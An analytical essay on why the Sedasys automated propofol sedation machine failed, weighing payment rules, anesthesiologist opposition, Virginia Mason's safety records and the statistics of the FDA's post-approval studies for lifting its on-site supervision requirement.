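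Sedasys's alarms could also be tiresome. The Americus Times-Recorder described a colonoscopy in Toledo during which a nurse repeatedly told the patient to breathe deeply because her oxygen level was setting off the machine's alarm. The patient was fine, and the reporter thought an anesthesiologist would probably have allowed more leeway.

The review's findings on satisfaction seem to conflict with the main trial, in which doctors rated Sedasys far above the older drugs. People were probably comparing it with different kinds of sedation. Moderate sedation with propofol was better for doctors used to midazolam, but worse for those used to patients lying completely still under an anesthesiologist's care. As more clinics switched to anesthesia professionals, more potential customers were in the second group. Ethicon couldn't easily have fixed this, because deeper sedation was what had worried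 the FDA.

The restriction to healthy patients probably reduced sales less. Soeren Mattke of the RAND Corporation told Ready that more than two-thirds of anesthesia services in these procedures went to low-risk patients, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Ethicon, which helped pay for his research, had an interest in a large estimate, but the estimate would have to be far too high for healthy patients to be a small market.

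### Europe and Canada

Sedasys could be sold abroad well before the FDA approved it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2010) announced that the European Union had cleared it for routine colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, and that Canada had approved it for use by "healthcare professional teams" in routine colonoscopy. If neither the EU nor Canada had required an anesthesia professional on site, and Sedasys had sold well there, the American requirement would seem to be the reason it failed.

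The public evidence doesn't settle either point. Ethicon's phrase about professional teams could describe a doctor and nurse working alone, but it doesn't rule out a requirement for backup. The FDA noted in 2013 that the company had not withdrawn Sedasys from either market, but gave no sales figures. The best clue comes from Lin and colleagues, who wrote that nobody had used this kind of machine in routine practice before they began in September 2014. If they meant worldwide and not just in the United States, Sedasys had not been used routinely in Europe or Canada despite more than four years of approval there.

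Weak sales abroad would not be surprising, because doctors there had other options. Lin and colleagues cite a German study of 24,441 outpatients who received propofol under an endoscopist's direction. *Endoscopist-Directed Propofol as an Adjunct to Standard Sedation* describes seven gastroenterologists at one Montreal hospital who gave propofol without an anesthetist between 2004 and 2012. Doctors outside the United States can also use target-controlled pumps, which calculate the infusion needed to reach a chosen concentration of the drug in the body and which the FDA has not approved. Mattke called Sedasys "a patch" for the American propofol label, so it would probably be less useful in countries where the label is less of an obstacle.

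Even so, Canada has been slow to adopt this kind of automation. *Nurse-Led Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol for Endoscopy* (Tsai, Reti et al., 2026) reports that most endoscopy there still relies on nurses giving fentanyl and midazolam. It describes a nurse-led pilot in Calgary with 83 patients who had been unable to complete an examination under ordinary sedation. The foreign evidence is thin, but it suggests that demand for Sedasys was limited even without the American requirement. It doesn't show what would have happened in the United States, where propofol was more popular and harder for nurses to give.

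### The same protocol on an ordinary pump

After losing Sedasys, Virginia Mason began in late 2016 to give propofol with the programmable infusion pumps that hospitals already own, rather than going back to midazolam. A nurse controlled the pump under the gastroenterologist's direction. Lin and colleagues describe the dosing and safety protocol as identical to the one they had used with Sedasys.

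*Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,331 procedures in which nurses gave propofol through an ordinary pump with 3,603 earlier ones using Sedasys and 3,809 using midazolam and fentanyl. At least 98.8 percent of procedures succeeded with each method. Average recovery time was 24.8 minutes with the ordinary pump, 31.7 with Sedasys and 52.4 with the older drugs. The last two figures match the hospital's earlier results for upper endoscopy, so they may apply only to that procedure. Satisfaction scores were generally highest with the ordinary pump. Four patients on the ordinary pump briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, compared with eight on Sedasys and three on the older drugs, and none had a serious complication from the sedation.

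The groups came from different years, and by 2016 the staff had two years' experience with propofol, so the ordinary pump may not be the reason for the faster recovery. There were also too few emergencies to show which method is safest. But the results weaken two of the complaints about Sedasys. A willing hospital used propofol successfully even though its ordinary pump could not raise the dose by itself either and it was still aiming for moderate sedation.

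The hospital later gave this kind of sedation to heavy drinkers, daily users of marijuana or opioids, and people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Doctors often refer these patients to anesthesiologists because midazolam works badly for them. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, by Lee, Nagra and colleagues, reports that between 95.1 and 100 percent of procedures succeeded, again without serious complications.

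The FDA's conditions on training and on-site backup applied only to Sedasys. After the change to an ordinary pump, they did not cover the same nurse giving the same drug to the same kind of patient, even though that pump had fewer built-in protections. Sedasys automatically stopped the propofol when a patient stopped breathing. With the ordinary pump, the nurse had to stop it, though a written protocol could require this.

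The restriction on the propofol label still applied when nurses used an ordinary pump, and the Society of Gastroenterology Nurses and Associates' *NAPS CAPS* notes that going against it raises liability questions for nurses, doctors and facilities. State nursing rules and the hospital's own rules on who may do what also apply to the task, whichever pump the nurse uses. Sedasys had offered a way to give propofol that complied with FDA labeling. Virginia Mason could manage without that because its own anesthesia department was involved, and two members of that department helped write the studies. A hospital with hostile anesthesiologists would probably have found the ordinary pump as hard to introduce as Sedasys.

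A hospital can attach all its conditions to the task of sedation instead of to a device. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non-anesthesiologist-administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* describes a hospital where gastroenterologists may give propofol only after an anesthesiologist's lecture and an assessment. A doctor and a nurse who are not performing the procedure must give the drug and watch the patient, and the chief of anesthesiology oversees the program. These requirements would all still apply if the hospital replaced the pump. The weakness is that each hospital sets its own standard, and this one did not require a minimum number of supervised cases. The FDA can set a standard for the whole country, but because it mainly regulates products, users can avoid its conditions by choosing a different product.

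### How much each explanation can carry

One way to weigh the four explanations is to imagine removing one obstacle at a time. Without the on-site requirement, a small clinic would have saved perhaps $74 to $185 a procedure, but it would still have had to pay for the machine and give up the chance of a separately billed anesthesia service. Hospitals would have saved almost nothing, although their anesthesiologists would have lost some leverage. The requirement may well have kept Sedasys out of freestanding clinics, but it can't explain why so few hospitals wanted it.

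If insurers had paid a single price for each colonoscopy, hospitals and clinics would have had a reason to look for cheaper propofol sedation, and a busy clinic could have afforded the on-site professional. Payment is therefore the strongest of the four explanations, although some hospitals and clinics would still have preferred midazolam. The evidence for the payment explanation comes from how American sedation developed in general, not from records of who turned Sedasys down.

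Opposition from anesthesiologists and the machine's technical limits account for some of Sedasys's lost sales, but there is no good way to say how many. Less opposition would have helped in individual hospitals, perhaps in many, but would not have changed who got the savings. A faster machine would have suited upper endoscopy better. One capable of deep sedation would have competed more directly with anesthesiologists, but would have been much harder to get approved.

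Sedasys also failed partly because Ethicon gave up on it during a restructuring, about 18 months after Virginia Mason started using it. Ethicon had deliberately kept the launch small, and a smaller company might have seen four hospitals as a beginning.

The commercial evidence therefore somewhat favors the view that the conditions were sensible caution over the view that they protected a profession by pricing the machine out of the market. A list of the hospitals and clinics that Ethicon approached, with their reasons for refusing, could change that judgment. So could the company's sales forecasts, or the supervision terms and sales figures from Europe and Canada. If many clinics had wanted Sedasys and refused it only because they had no anesthesia professional on site, the requirement to have one would explain much more of the failure.

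## Whether the required supervisors made patients safer

The FDA required two kinds of supervisor for Sedasys, a bedside operator who watched the patient throughout and an anesthesia professional who waited to be called. In the first year at Virginia Mason, the bedside team treated breathing problems in 22 of 2,677 colonoscopies, or about one in 120. It called an anesthesiologist once, and by then the patient was recovering.

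### Four tests for two supervisors

The four tests of meaningful oversight give nearly opposite results for the two roles.

| | Bedside operator | On-site anesthesia professional |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the patient and all the machine's readings | Has none until someone calls |
| Time | Is there from the start, with no other job | Depends on when the call comes and how far away they are |
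| Skill | Trained, but rarely has to help a patient breathe | Does this routinely |
| Authority | Controls the machine on the doctor's orders | Can assist or advise once called |

The bedside operator had good information. According to the FDA, the machine's monitor showed how quickly the patient was responding to the squeeze test, next to the other readings. At Virginia Mason, the nurse also had time to use this information because a technician helped the doctor with tasks such as removing polyps. The hospital therefore had the three-person team that the FDA's advisory panel had wanted the label to require, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*.

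It is less clear whether the nurse could stop the propofol without an order. Lin and colleagues write only that the nurse changed the infusion rate on the gastroenterologist's spoken orders. A doctor steering a scope through a bend in the colon may be slow to give an order to stop. Sedasys made this less dangerous by stopping the propofol automatically when breathing failed, and a nurse doesn't need an order to lift a patient's chin to open the airway.

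Requiring an anesthesia professional on site could make up for a bedside team that lacked skill, but not for one that wasn't paying attention, because the anesthesia professional had the most skill and the least information.

Even then, it could help only in certain emergencies. A specialist who arrives after four minutes may save the patient if the team can get some air in with a mask but can't restore normal breathing, but may be too late if the team can't get any air in. Most of the problems at Virginia Mason were much milder, and the bedside team resolved them before a specialist could have done anything.

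### The first year at Virginia Mason

Seventeen gastroenterologists performed the 2,677 colonoscopies between September 2014 and August 2015. All were certified in advanced cardiac life support and had formal training on the machine, and an anesthesia professional was always available in the building.

In 20 patients (0.7 percent), oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent. The team lifted the patient's chin and reduced or briefly stopped the propofol. Another 21 patients had low blood pressure without symptoms, which the team treated by lowering the dose. Two patients had a larger drop in oxygen and needed help breathing with a mask for less than a minute. In one of these two cases, the gastroenterologist called for the anesthesiologist, who did not intervene because the patient recovered quickly. One patient died two weeks later of ischemic colitis, in which the bowel loses its blood supply.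 Lin and colleagues attributed the death to the disease, which the colonoscopy had revealed, not to the sedation.

Lin and colleagues defined a serious adverse event as any heart or breathing problem that led to mask ventilation or an emergency call for anesthesia staff. Two events related to sedation met that definition, but they conclude that there were none. Their conclusion is reasonable in ordinary language, because the patients came to no lasting harm. But a regulator who read only the summary would miss the two cases that matter most for judging the supervisors.

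The two cases that needed a mask are good evidence that the bedside operator mattered, because the machine couldn't hold a mask to a patient's face. Those two patients might also have recovered without one, but no hospital would withhold it to find out. Some of the 20 milder cases might have resolved without the chin lift, since the machine was already responding, but nobody can say how many.

The case for the bedside team is stronger in upper endoscopy. In the hospital's later comparison of Sedasys with an ordinary pump, there were eight brief mask ventilations in 3,603 Sedasys procedures. The first year's 2,677 colonoscopies and 926 upper endoscopies also add up to 3,603, so six of the eight ventilations apparently occurred in upper endoscopy and two in colonoscopy. That would make the rate about 1 in 150 for upper endoscopy and 1 in 1,340 for colonoscopy. Chance would rarely produce so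 large a gap, and it is in the direction Sibert had predicted.

The study has weaknesses as evidence on safety. Lin and colleagues compared recovery times with those of 2,286 patients who had received midazolam and fentanyl the year before, but they could not retrieve complications for that group, so they couldn't show whether Sedasys was safer than what it replaced. An earlier study of the hospital's first three months with Sedasys found similar complication rates in both groups, but it included only 244 Sedasys patients. Five of the authors had been consultants for Sedasys, and the team was reporting on its own unit. Consulting ties could more easily have influenced judgments such as whether a dip in oxygen was "mild" than the reporting of deaths.

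### What one call for help can prove

There was one call for help, and the help turned out not to be needed. This could mean that the anesthesiologist was unnecessary, or only that serious emergencies are rare.

Suppose that one colonoscopy patient in 5,000 needs a rescue, meaning hands-on help from an anesthesia professional after the bedside team has failed to manage the patient's breathing. A hospital that performs 2,677 colonoscopies in a year would still have a 59 percent chance of seeing no rescues. Even at a rate of 1 in 900, it would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. If American clinics used the machine for a million colonoscopies a year, a rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean 200 patients a year whose lives might depend on having an anesthesia professional nearby.

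Each rescue would cost much more in a small clinic than in a hospital that already employs an anesthesiologist. By the rough estimates given earlier, having the professional on site adds about $4 to a procedure in such a hospital and $74 in a small clinic with one busy room. At one rescue in 5,000 procedures, that comes to $20,000 per rescue in the hospital and $370,000 in the clinic. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so even the clinic's anesthesiologist would be worth paying for if at least one rescue in 27 prevented a death. If the true rate is one rescue in 500,000 procedures, the clinic would spend $37 million per rescue. The Virginia Mason results are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

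Larger studies of propofol given without anesthesiologists are somewhat more informative. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, describes a series of more than 36,000 endoscopies in which nurses gave propofol. Fewer than 0.2 percent of patients needed assisted ventilation for a breathing problem, and none died or suffered permanent injury, so the true rate of death or permanent injury is probably below 1 in 12,000. This is strong evidence that trained nurses can safely give propofol to well-chosen patients. But if those units had anesthesiologists nearby, the series doesn't show that nurses could manage without them.

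*Impact of Non‐Anesthesiologist‐Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System* compares propofol sedation with and without an anesthesiologist. Among 2,491 colonoscopies in which the endoscopy team gave propofol, 1.7 percent of patients had a complication such as low oxygen or a slow heartbeat, and the endoscopist managed every complication without severe consequences. After the investigators matched patients to make the groups more alike, complications occurred in 9 of 256 patients without an anesthesiologist and 1 of 174 with one. The study reports no significant difference (p = 0.249).

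That is too reassuring, because with only ten complications, the study can neither establish nor rule out that anesthesiologists prevented others. A simple comparison of the totals, 9 against 1, gives a p-value of about 0.05, and the published figure may be higher because it also compares the types of complication. The anesthesiologists' patients did better even though they received three times as much propofol on average. The study also tested anesthesiologists who gave the drug themselves, a much stronger safeguard than having one on call.

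### The 2015 recall

In May 2015, while Virginia Mason was still collecting its first-year results, Ethicon began recalling Sedasys. The FDA put the recall in class I, its most serious category, for defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System, SEDPRU01* lists 14 affected units and describes the recall as voluntary.

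The problem arose because hospital staff had used disinfecting methods that the instructions didn't specify, which degraded the plastic of the machine's control unit. According to the recall record published by ICIJ, Ethicon wrote to customers on May 27. It asked them to tell everyone who used the machine, post the notice where staff would see it, return a form within three business days, and contact the company if they had concerns about the condition of their units. The record lists no instruction to take the machines out of use. The FDA closed the recall in May 2016.

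The recall record lists Ethicon as having found the problem but includes no details of how. A nurse might have reported a crack, or a company technician might have noticed one during maintenance. The recall is therefore no evidence for or against the supervisors' ability to spot faults.

The recall shows a danger that the supervisors' jobs barely covered. Cleaning between procedures gradually damaged the machines' casings. A nurse watching a patient's breathing has no particular reason to inspect the casing, and an anesthesiologist in another room can't. A manufacturer that services machines at several hospitals can see the pattern much more easily. Virginia Mason had seven machines in use by December 2014, so perhaps half of the recalled units were in one building, but even there a single worn casing could have looked like ordinary wear.

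### When one anesthesiologist covers several rooms

The FDA's definition of "immediately available" set no limit on how many rooms one professional could cover. The best evidence that the number of rooms might matter comes from major surgery.

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), a study in JAMA Surgery, used records from 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The investigators calculated how many overlapping operations each anesthesiologist was covering, based on sign-in and sign-out times. They matched patients by health, type of surgery and hospital, which left 578,815 for analysis. The main outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

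| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication | Extra cases compared with one to two operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | About 1 in 530 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | About 1 in 145 |

These differences are statistically significant and grow with the workload, as one would expect if stretched supervision harms patients. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* explains that every patient still had a nurse anesthetist, a trainee or another anesthesia clinician with them throughout. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at Michigan, said that covering four rooms was possible but that hospitals should reserve it for situations they think are safe.

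The study was observational. An anesthesiologist may cover four operations on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, and patients might do worse on those days because the wards are understaffed too. Matching patients on recorded facts can't correct for this if staffing wasn't recorded. The outcome also included infections and urinary complications, some of which have little to do with how fast an anesthesiologist reaches the room.

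Applying the result to Sedasys is harder still. Healthy colonoscopy patients have far fewer emergencies than people having major surgery, so they would less often need a backup who was busy elsewhere. But the Sedasys room had no anesthesia clinician, so a patient who did need the backup would have less help while waiting. The study supports limiting how many rooms one professional covers, or at least naming a substitute for when that professional is busy with another case, but it doesn't show what the limit should be for colonoscopy.

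Other research is less favorable to supervision. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* compared 8,309 operations by supervised trainee surgeons with 3,056 by trainees working alone. After adjustment, the risk of death was almost identical, with a hazard ratio of 1.01 (1 means no difference). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 1.16, so the risk when trainees worked alone could have been anywhere from 12 percent lower to 16 percent higher. Senior surgeons probably chose to supervise the harder operations, which would hide some of the benefit of supervision.

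The same problem affects studies of nurse anesthetists, who are fully trained to give anesthesia. By 2024, 22 American states had opted out of a federal rule that required a physician to supervise them. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion* reports that some studies found more deaths without an anesthesiologist's direction, others found no difference, and it is almost impossible to adjust properly for which patients each group treats. After more than 20 years, researchers still disagree about whether this far more common kind of supervision saves lives, so the FDA was unlikely to get a clear answer from a few thousand colonoscopies.

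### Alarms that usually need no action

A bedside operator who has heard hundreds of harmless alarms may respond more slowly to the one that matters, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. Lin and colleagues didn't count alarms or measure how quickly nurses responded, but the main trial allows a rough estimate. About 35 percent of its Sedasys colonoscopy patients stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds at some point. If the same share did so at Virginia Mason, and the machine sounded an alarm each time, about 940 patients would have set one off. Two patients needed a mask, so nurses would have heard the alarm with roughly 470 patients for every one who needed help breathing.

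Virginia Mason's doctors gradually stopped giving fentanyl beforehand, which may have reduced the number of pauses, so this is only a rough guide. Still, Sedasys probably sounded many more alarms for harmless events than for dangerous ones. People with insulin pumps responded to tiresome alarms by switching off the automation. After a red alarm, Sedasys waited for a clinician to restart the propofol. After many harmless alarms, a sedation nurse may come to restart it out of habit, which is harder to notice than switching off the automation.

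A machine that rarely needs help can also make its supervisor too trusting. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a partly self-driving car that goes 100,000 kilometers before it gets into trouble. By then the driver trusts it too much to take over in time. At Virginia Mason's rate, a nurse who assisted with ten colonoscopies a day would go more than six months between mask ventilations.

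This was probably less of a problem with Sedasys than with the car, because Sedasys left the nurse plenty to do. Clinicians often gave extra doses, and only they could raise the rate. Someone who has just changed a dose has a reason to watch its effect. A more capable machine that adjusted the sedative in both directions by itself would have removed that reason.

Researchers could have tested automation bias with Sedasys directly by giving trained teams a false reading in simulation, such as normal oxygen in a patient who was turning blue, and counting how many believed the monitor. The Virginia Mason study did not include such a test, and nobody can estimate the bias from its low complication rate, because most patients were never in danger.

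### Whether clinicians lose skills to the machine

The clearest evidence on lost skill also comes from colonoscopy, but it concerns finding polyps. Four Polish centers introduced computer-aided detection, software that highlights possible polyps on the doctor's screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology examined doctors' own performance afterward. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives the results.

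The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The decline remained after adjustment for other factors, but the study had no comparison group of centers without the software, so a change in the season or in the mix of patients could explain some of it.

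A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they no longer had it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

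| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group was significantly worse without it afterward. But the last phase, which tested for that decline, was small. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also tested slightly different conditions. The Polish doctors worked without the software at centers that had adopted it, so they may have come to rely on it, while the Norwegian doctors had to get used to its absence.

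Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the studies don't establish it. For Sedasys, the more relevant worry is that the bedside team seldom used mask ventilation in the first place. Eight mask ventilations a year, shared among 17 gastroenterologists, would give each doctor one about every two years. That is too little practice to keep anyone good at it, with or without a machine. Hospitals would have to maintain the skill through regular simulation, because the original training course isn't enough on its own.

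Nurses at Virginia Mason seem to have kept their dosing skills when the hospital moved them to ordinary pumps in late 2016. Lin and colleagues described the change as seamless and reported more than 200 procedures within a few months. Sedasys had always required clinicians to choose the rate, so they had kept practicing this. The team was describing a program it was promoting, but the hospital's later safety results are consistent with its account.

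### Safety without intervening

Counting interventions may miss most of what an anesthesiologist contributes. A good anesthesiologist screens out patients with dangerous airways, teaches nurses to recognize when a patient's breathing is failing, and insists on a working mask in every room. If these precautions work, nobody needs to call the anesthesiologist, so defenders of the on-site requirement can argue that a year with one call is a sign of its success.

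Virginia Mason's choice of patients surely accounts for much of the low complication rate. It used Sedasys only in a unit for relatively healthy outpatients and sent sicker people and complex procedures elsewhere. It excluded anyone with chronic heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or a body mass index above 40. About 37 of the colonoscopy patients were in a less healthy class than the FDA had approved, but their illnesses did not involve the heart or lungs. Two members of the anesthesia department co-wrote the study. *Advances in Analgosedation and Periprocedural Care for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2023 review, also recommends that a specialist physician assess complicated patients beforehand, looking for signs such as an unusually shaped face or airway.

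But choosing patients and training nurses happen before the procedure. An exclusion list works just as well if the anesthesiologist who wrote it is in another city on the day. The FDA had separate conditions for patient health and operator training, which would have stayed in force without an anesthesiologist on site. The argument is a good reason to involve anesthesiologists in running a sedation program, but a weaker reason to require one in the building for every routine colonoscopy.

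Readiness does require someone to be there. A gastroenterologist who knows that help is two minutes away may call before a difficult airway becomes an emergency, as the one at Virginia Mason apparently did. A clinic that knows this could also be tempted to accept riskier patients. Neither effect has been quantified. The case for readiness is stronger for upper endoscopy, where the Virginia Mason team had to use a mask about nine times as often. The FDA applied the same on-site requirement to both procedures.

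## Whether a supervision condition can ever be lifted

When the FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, it set out what could end the requirement for an anesthesia professional on site. Ethicon had to run two post-approval studies, one on how the bedside team responded to alarms and one on how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. The FDA counted only hands-on rescues of oversedated patients whom the bedside team had failed to help. If these almost never happened, there would be little reason to pay someone to stand by. In defining a rescue this way, the FDA also defined what the backup person was for, which critics of human oversight say regulators seldom do.

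The FDA named the study results that would keep the requirement in place, but said only that the studies "may enable" its removal. Ethicon therefore did not know whether passing both studies would be enough.

### The alarm study

The plan was to enroll 866 patients having routine colonoscopies or upper endoscopies at several hospitals, leaving 840 after an expected 3 percent dropped out. Staff would record every yellow or red alarm for low oxygen. The team had to check the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and give an appropriate treatment after a red one. A committee would review any apparent failure to respond, and a single confirmed failure would keep the on-site requirement in place.

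A rule that allows no failures becomes harder to meet as the number of alarms grows. If a team responds to each alarm with probability *p*, and one response doesn't affect the next, its chance of responding to all *n* alarms is *p* to the power of *n*. With 100 alarms, a team that is 99 percent reliable has a 37 percent chance of a perfect record, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable has a 90 percent chance. With 300 alarms, those chances fall to 5 percent and 74 percent.

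The study could easily have produced more than 100 alarms. In the main trial, oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent in 5 percent of Sedasys patients having colonoscopy and 12 percent of those having upper endoscopy. At those rates, it would fall that low in between 42 and 101 of 840 patients. The yellow alarm sounded earlier, at 92 percent, and the same patient could set it off several times.

Many missed yellow alarms would have been harmless, because the machine would already have suspended the propofol and raised the oxygen. One nurse's lapse with a patient in no danger could still have kept the requirement in force for every hospital in the country. Yet a perfect record would have proved fairly little. A team that responds to only 97 percent of alarms has about a 5 percent chance of responding to 100 in a row, and nurses probably respond better than usual when they know someone is recording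 every alarm. The study's definition also covered only low oxygen, although pauses in breathing were much more common in the main trial.

### How many patients it takes to show that rescues are rare

The larger study was to enroll 7,430 patients and show with 99 percent confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 needed a rescue. The FDA did not explain why it chose that rate.

Suppose the true rate of rescues is 1 in 1,000. The chance that *n* patients in a row need no rescue is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 1 percent at about 4,600 patients. A study of that size with no rescues would therefore justify 99 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A study with one rescue would need more patients to justify the same confidence, because the chance of seeing at most one rescue falls to 1 percent more slowly than the chance of seeing none.

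| Rescues in the study | Patients needed for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| None | About 4,600 |
| One | About 6,640 |
| Two | About 8,400 |

With 7,430 patients, the study could still meet its confidence target with one rescue. Two rescues would have given about 98 percent confidence, just short of the target, and the FDA's rule was that two would fail the study. The figure of 7,430 probably comes from a stricter version of the same calculation. A two-sided 99 percent confidence interval leaves half a percent at each end, and with one rescue its upper limit reaches 1 in 1,000 at almost exactly 7,430 patients.

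In addition to the count, the FDA required Ethicon to investigate the cause of a first rescue, and the agency would review the findings. The study would fail if poor training was to blame, but could continue if the patient would have needed a rescue however well the team was trained. This made sense because the FDA mainly wanted to know whether the new training worked. But it is hard to tell from one case whether better training would have helped, and Ethicon, which had the most to lose, would have written the first account.

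The next table gives the chance of passing for different true rates. The middle column applies if the FDA blames training for a single rescue, and the right-hand column if it doesn't.

| True rate of rescue | Chance of no rescues in 7,430 patients | Chance of no more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48% | 83% |
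| 1 in 50,000 | 86% | 99% |

A machine with a rescue rate of 1 in 5,000 would be five times better than the FDA's standard, but would still fail the study at least 44 percent of the time. The study protected well against lifting the requirement by mistake but poorly against keeping it by mistake. A study with 4,200 more patients, about 11,600 in total, could have allowed up to four rescues with the same 99 percent confidence, and the same machine would have passed it 91 percent of the time.

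The machine could have passed and still done a good deal of harm. If American clinics used it for a million colonoscopies a year, a rescue rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean that nearly 1,000 patients a year needed rescue, some of them in clinics where nobody could carry it out.

Less serious events are more common, so differences in their rates can be detected sooner. The study also counted patients who needed a mask and bag or an artificial airway. At the rate of mask ventilation that Lin and colleagues reported at Virginia Mason, a study of 7,430 would have about 16 cases. That is enough to notice whether one hospital is doing much worse than the others, but the comparison is useful for this decision only if places with more mask ventilations also have more rescues.

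Another weakness of the design was that both studies covered colonoscopy and upper endoscopy together. Most of the mask ventilations at Virginia Mason were apparently in upper endoscopy, so two rescues in that procedure could have kept the requirement in place for colonoscopy, where it may have been less necessary. The FDA could have judged the procedures separately, much as it widened the age limits for insulin systems one age group at a time.

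The other weakness is that the alarm study excluded some patients the approval covered. According to Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a copy of the study's public registration, it excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more or diagnosed sleep apnea, as the main trial had. If the FDA had lifted the requirement based on this study, clinics could have sedated the patients most likely to have trouble breathing with no specialist in the building and no alarm data on people like them.

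### How far the studies got

The FDA's May 2013 approval of the device referred to protocols for both studies, dated March 2013. beudamed's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, a copy of an FDA entry, shows that the agency received a study protocol for formal approval on May 28, 2014, and approved it on October 7. A second beudamed entry with the same title shows that the FDA approved another protocol on November 3. Half of the 34 months between the device's approval and Ethicon's exit in March 2016 had passed before the FDA approved either protocol.

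FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated but gives no reason or enrollment figures. The alarm study's registration lists 51 patients at a single site, or 6 percent of the target. At the main trial's rates of low oxygen, three to six of them would have had an episode, so the study provided almost no evidence of how reliably nurses respond.

Ethicon's exit probably caused both terminations. Ready (2016) reported in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* that the company said no safety concerns had prompted its decision. A company in that position would want to say so, but Virginia Mason's head of gastroenterology also told Ready that the hospital had a strong interest in continuing with the machine.

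The alarm study was well behind the schedule that the FDA later recommended for such studies. The 2022 guidance, which did not apply at the time, recommends enrolling 20 percent of the patients within 12 months of protocol approval and half within 18. Ethicon had enrolled 6 percent when it gave up after about 17 months. But even a study that kept to the schedule would have been only about half full when Ethicon left, so a company that enrolls patients on time can also leave the market before anyone learns whether a condition was necessary.

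The FDA's database now lists Scott Laboratories as the applicant instead of Ethicon, so the approval evidently has a new holder. If Scott Laboratories wanted to sell Sedasys again, it would presumably have to start under the existing on-site requirement.

### Whether the condition cut off its own evidence

A supervision condition can keep the manufacturer from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. The condition makes the device more expensive or awkward to use, so fewer hospitals buy it and fewer patients have it. That leaves too few patients to enroll in a study showing that the condition is unnecessary. The problem is worse when the harm is rare, because the study then needs more patients.

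This explanation doesn't fit Sedasys very well. Virginia Mason used the machine in 4,029 sessions in its first year. At that pace, one hospital could have supplied 866 patients in about 11 weeks and 7,430 in about 22 months. Not every patient would have been eligible or willing, and the alarm study was meant to involve several hospitals. But Virginia Mason's seven machines handled about 575 sessions each. If all 14 units in the 2015 recall notice reproduced on the website PlainRecalls had been used as often, they would have reached 7,430 patients in 11 months. The country had enough machines to run the study, but most of them were apparently little used.

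Every hospital that had a machine was supposed to have met the on-site requirement already, so the requirement doesn't explain why the machines were idle. It also doesn't explain what happened at the University of Chicago, where the director of anesthesia services, Jeffrey Apfelbaum, wanted to try Sedasys. Ethicon demonstrated the machine and trained a group of gastroenterologists and nurses there, but withdrew it before they could start. Apfelbaum told Ready that uptake had been "extraordinarily slow". He also wasn't sure that the savings on anesthesia would cover the disposable heart-monitor pads and prefilled propofol cassettes that hospitals had to buy from Ethicon.

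Johnson & Johnson said in 2013 that it planned only a limited introduction, beginning in 2014. The slow launch, the late protocols and the company's commercial decision to leave are enough to explain why the studies never finished.

The condition may still have weakened Ethicon's reasons to invest. The main reward for completing the studies would have been access to small clinics without anesthesia staff. Insurers' payment rules gave those clinics little reason to buy Sedasys anyway, so the reward may not have looked worth the cost of following more than 8,000 patients. Ethicon would also have paid to validate a training program that competitors could use. The FDA noted that the program was not specific to Sedasys and could serve any future machine of its kind.

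The quality-control records that Lin and colleagues collected at Virginia Mason come closest to a completed study. There were no rescues in 2,677 colonoscopies, which puts the 99 percent upper limit on the rescue rate at about 1 in 580. The hospital therefore had more than half of the 4,600 patients it would have needed. If the FDA had arranged for hospitals to report rescues in a common format, regardless of who made the pump, the evidence could have kept growing after Ethicon left. The same hospital gave propofol with an ordinary pump in 3,331 more procedures within eight months.

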